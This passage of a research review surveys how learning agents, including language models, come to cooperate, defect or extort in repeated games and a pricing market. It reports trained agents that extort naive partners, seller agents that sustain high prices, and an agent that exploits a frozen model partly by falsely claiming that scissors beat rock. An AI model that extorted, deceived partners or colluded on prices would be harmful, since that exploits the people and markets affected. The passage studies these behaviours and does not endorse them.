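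In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained an agent from experience instead of using the calculation. The agent plays a series of games with a partner that updates its policy between games. It can see the earlier games, and training credits each of its moves with rewards from later games as well as the current one, so it can discover that a move changes what the partner learns without access to the partner's parameters. Because a partner usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, one move can affect the agent's later rewards across the whole batch, and the method counts all of them. Agents trained with an earlier method that gave too much weight to the current game learned to defect from the start.

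These agents learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma by keeping them cooperating early in the series and exploiting them towards the end. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each one's policy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both became cooperative. Agents also learned to cooperate with one another in groups that included naive learners, but kept defecting against one another in groups without them.

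Meulemans and colleagues use this result to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. After one or a few simulated learning steps, this learner still resembles another LOLA agent, so the rule combines the incentive to extort with the effect of facing an extortioner. After many simulated steps, the resemblance disappears, and LOLA pairs try to extort each other and earn little.

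Language models can also learn extortion. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two agents a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after its partner had updated five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, that agent averaged 3.96 a round and its naive partner 0.10, although the partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a partner gains nothing, the same method led both agents to hunt stag. Awareness of a partner's learning therefore produces cooperation only when the game or the other player makes exploitation unprofitable.

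### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper rule. An *advantage* is the amount by which a move's long-run reward exceeds what the player could expect in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses this score instead:

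A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)]

A₂ is the partner's advantage, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. The added term therefore works as follows:

| Agent's recent results | Move that helps the partner | Move that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
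| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

For example, the sum is usually negative after a partner defects on the agent, so the added term discourages cooperation, whereas it encourages cooperation after the partner cooperates. Duque and colleagues derived the rule by assuming that the partner chooses actions like a Boltzmann Q-learner. They also proved that LOLA's extra term can be written as a product of the two players' advantages. In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, small networks trained with the rule learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

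Piche and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, using eight random seeds per game. They had the model play about half its training games against earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and with an agent that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. Over ten rounds against that opponent, a strict tit-for-tat player would average 0.9 and the opponent 1.4.

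The results in Trust-and-Split were less tidy. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents by GRPO on the sum of both players' rewards.

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards | Own rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own rewards | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
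| Advantage Alignment | Own rewards | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on summed rewards produced nearly perfect cooperation but left agents with no defence against a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment produced less cooperation, but its agents lost little to greedy ones and moderately exploited unconditional cooperators. Two of the eight runs ended in persistent defection, which lowers the average for Advantage Alignment pairs. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

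The added term was essential. In three-seed tests, pairs averaged 2.96 in the prisoner's dilemma with it and 1.0 without it, even though both versions trained against earlier copies. The method did not transfer to another model, Olmo 3, where all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires the partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards, which an independent learner doesn't have.

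The researchers then froze one player and trained a new agent against it with ordinary GRPO. In Trust-and-Split, the new agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because greed no longer increased its reward. A naive learner can evidently learn to cooperate from a partner that already reciprocates.

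### What training teaches sellers

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows how much the training partner matters in a market. Tran and Yu trained small language models, mainly Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, in Calvano and colleagues' pricing game. Some models trained against copies of themselves, and others against a scripted seller. One script copied the model's last price. The other, a "cheater", undercut the monopoly price in about half of periods, but would stop for ten periods if the model responded with a costly price war.

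After training, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10% for one period. They compared the result with a duplicate market that had the same random draws but no forced cut. A seller that maximised only its current profit would respond with a price cut about 0.4 times as large as the forced one. The table shows the first run of each kind.

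| Trained against | Usual price | Profit, relative to competition | Share of the cut that the rival followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own copies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Seller that copies prices | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

Agents trained against their own copies learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored their rivals. Agents trained against a price-copying seller learned that undercutting didn't pay, but they never learned to respond to a rival's price cut. When one of them played against its own copy, cutting its price was profitable and the copy didn't punish it. Only the agents trained against cheaters learned to match price cuts, and an observer could not have detected this difference from prices alone.

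Even their punishment of price cuts was weak. In four of nine runs, the pair kept prices high and a 10% price cut lost money. But cuts of 5% or less were still profitable in the pairs that held high prices. As with the Q-learning sellers, a longer deviation might still have been profitable.

None of the language models learned the price war on its own, although it would have earned them more than matching. GRPO can reinforce only moves that the model makes, and each of the nine runs tried the price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cheat. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned it in 49 of 50 runs with 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 with the same amount. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in place of one in ten of the model's replies to cheating, all four runs learned it, but three used it only in situations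 like those where the researchers had forced it.

### Does the defection come from Q-learning?

Mutual defection also arises with methods other than Q-learning. GRPO, PPO and LOLA's naive baseline all led to it, although they adjust policies directly instead of choosing actions from a Q-table. Q-learning may even be more favourable to cooperation. GRPO compares moves within a batch of games, where the partner's policy stays the same, so it is less prone to the outdated comparisons that can lead Q-learners to cooperate. In the pricing game, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners averaged a profit gain of 85%, against about 10% for the language model trained against its own copies. That comparison is uneven, though, because the Q-learners had a higher discount factor and trained for millions of periods, compared with about 100,000 for the language models.

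The short games can't fully explain the defection. When players know which round is last, they can defect in it without retaliation, which undermines cooperation in earlier rounds too. But Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length, and the naive learners in Foerster and colleagues' experiments defected in a game without a last round. The language models also learned to defect despite starting with a cooperative policy.

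The payoffs are a more serious limitation. In the prisoner's dilemmas used by Piche and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues, win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1. The rewards in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment imply payoffs of about 4, 3, 1 and 0. Patient players could sustain win-stay lose-shift there, but by Meylahn and Schäfer's measure, learners can always leave it more easily than they can leave mutual defection. Memory-one Q-learners would probably defect in these games too. A fairer comparison would train language models on a game in which Q-learners often cooperate, such as Kasberger and colleagues' version with a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95.

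There is also direct evidence that independent reward-seeking can lead to cooperation without a special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models with independent advantage actor-critic in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one policy drawn at random, without being told which it faced. The learners learned to cooperate with each other. When they trained only against another learner, or knew which kind of opponent they faced, they defected.

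Weis and colleagues argue that an agent facing unknown partners must learn how each one behaves during the game and adapt to it. Another learner can profit by steering this adaptation, and when two such agents steer each other, both move towards cooperation. This seems to depend on the variety of partners. Piche and colleagues' agents also met different opponents when they trained against earlier versions of themselves, but they still defected without the added term. Earlier versions of one agent may be too alike to require much adaptation, whereas a random set of policies includes some that reciprocate and some that an agent can safely exploit.
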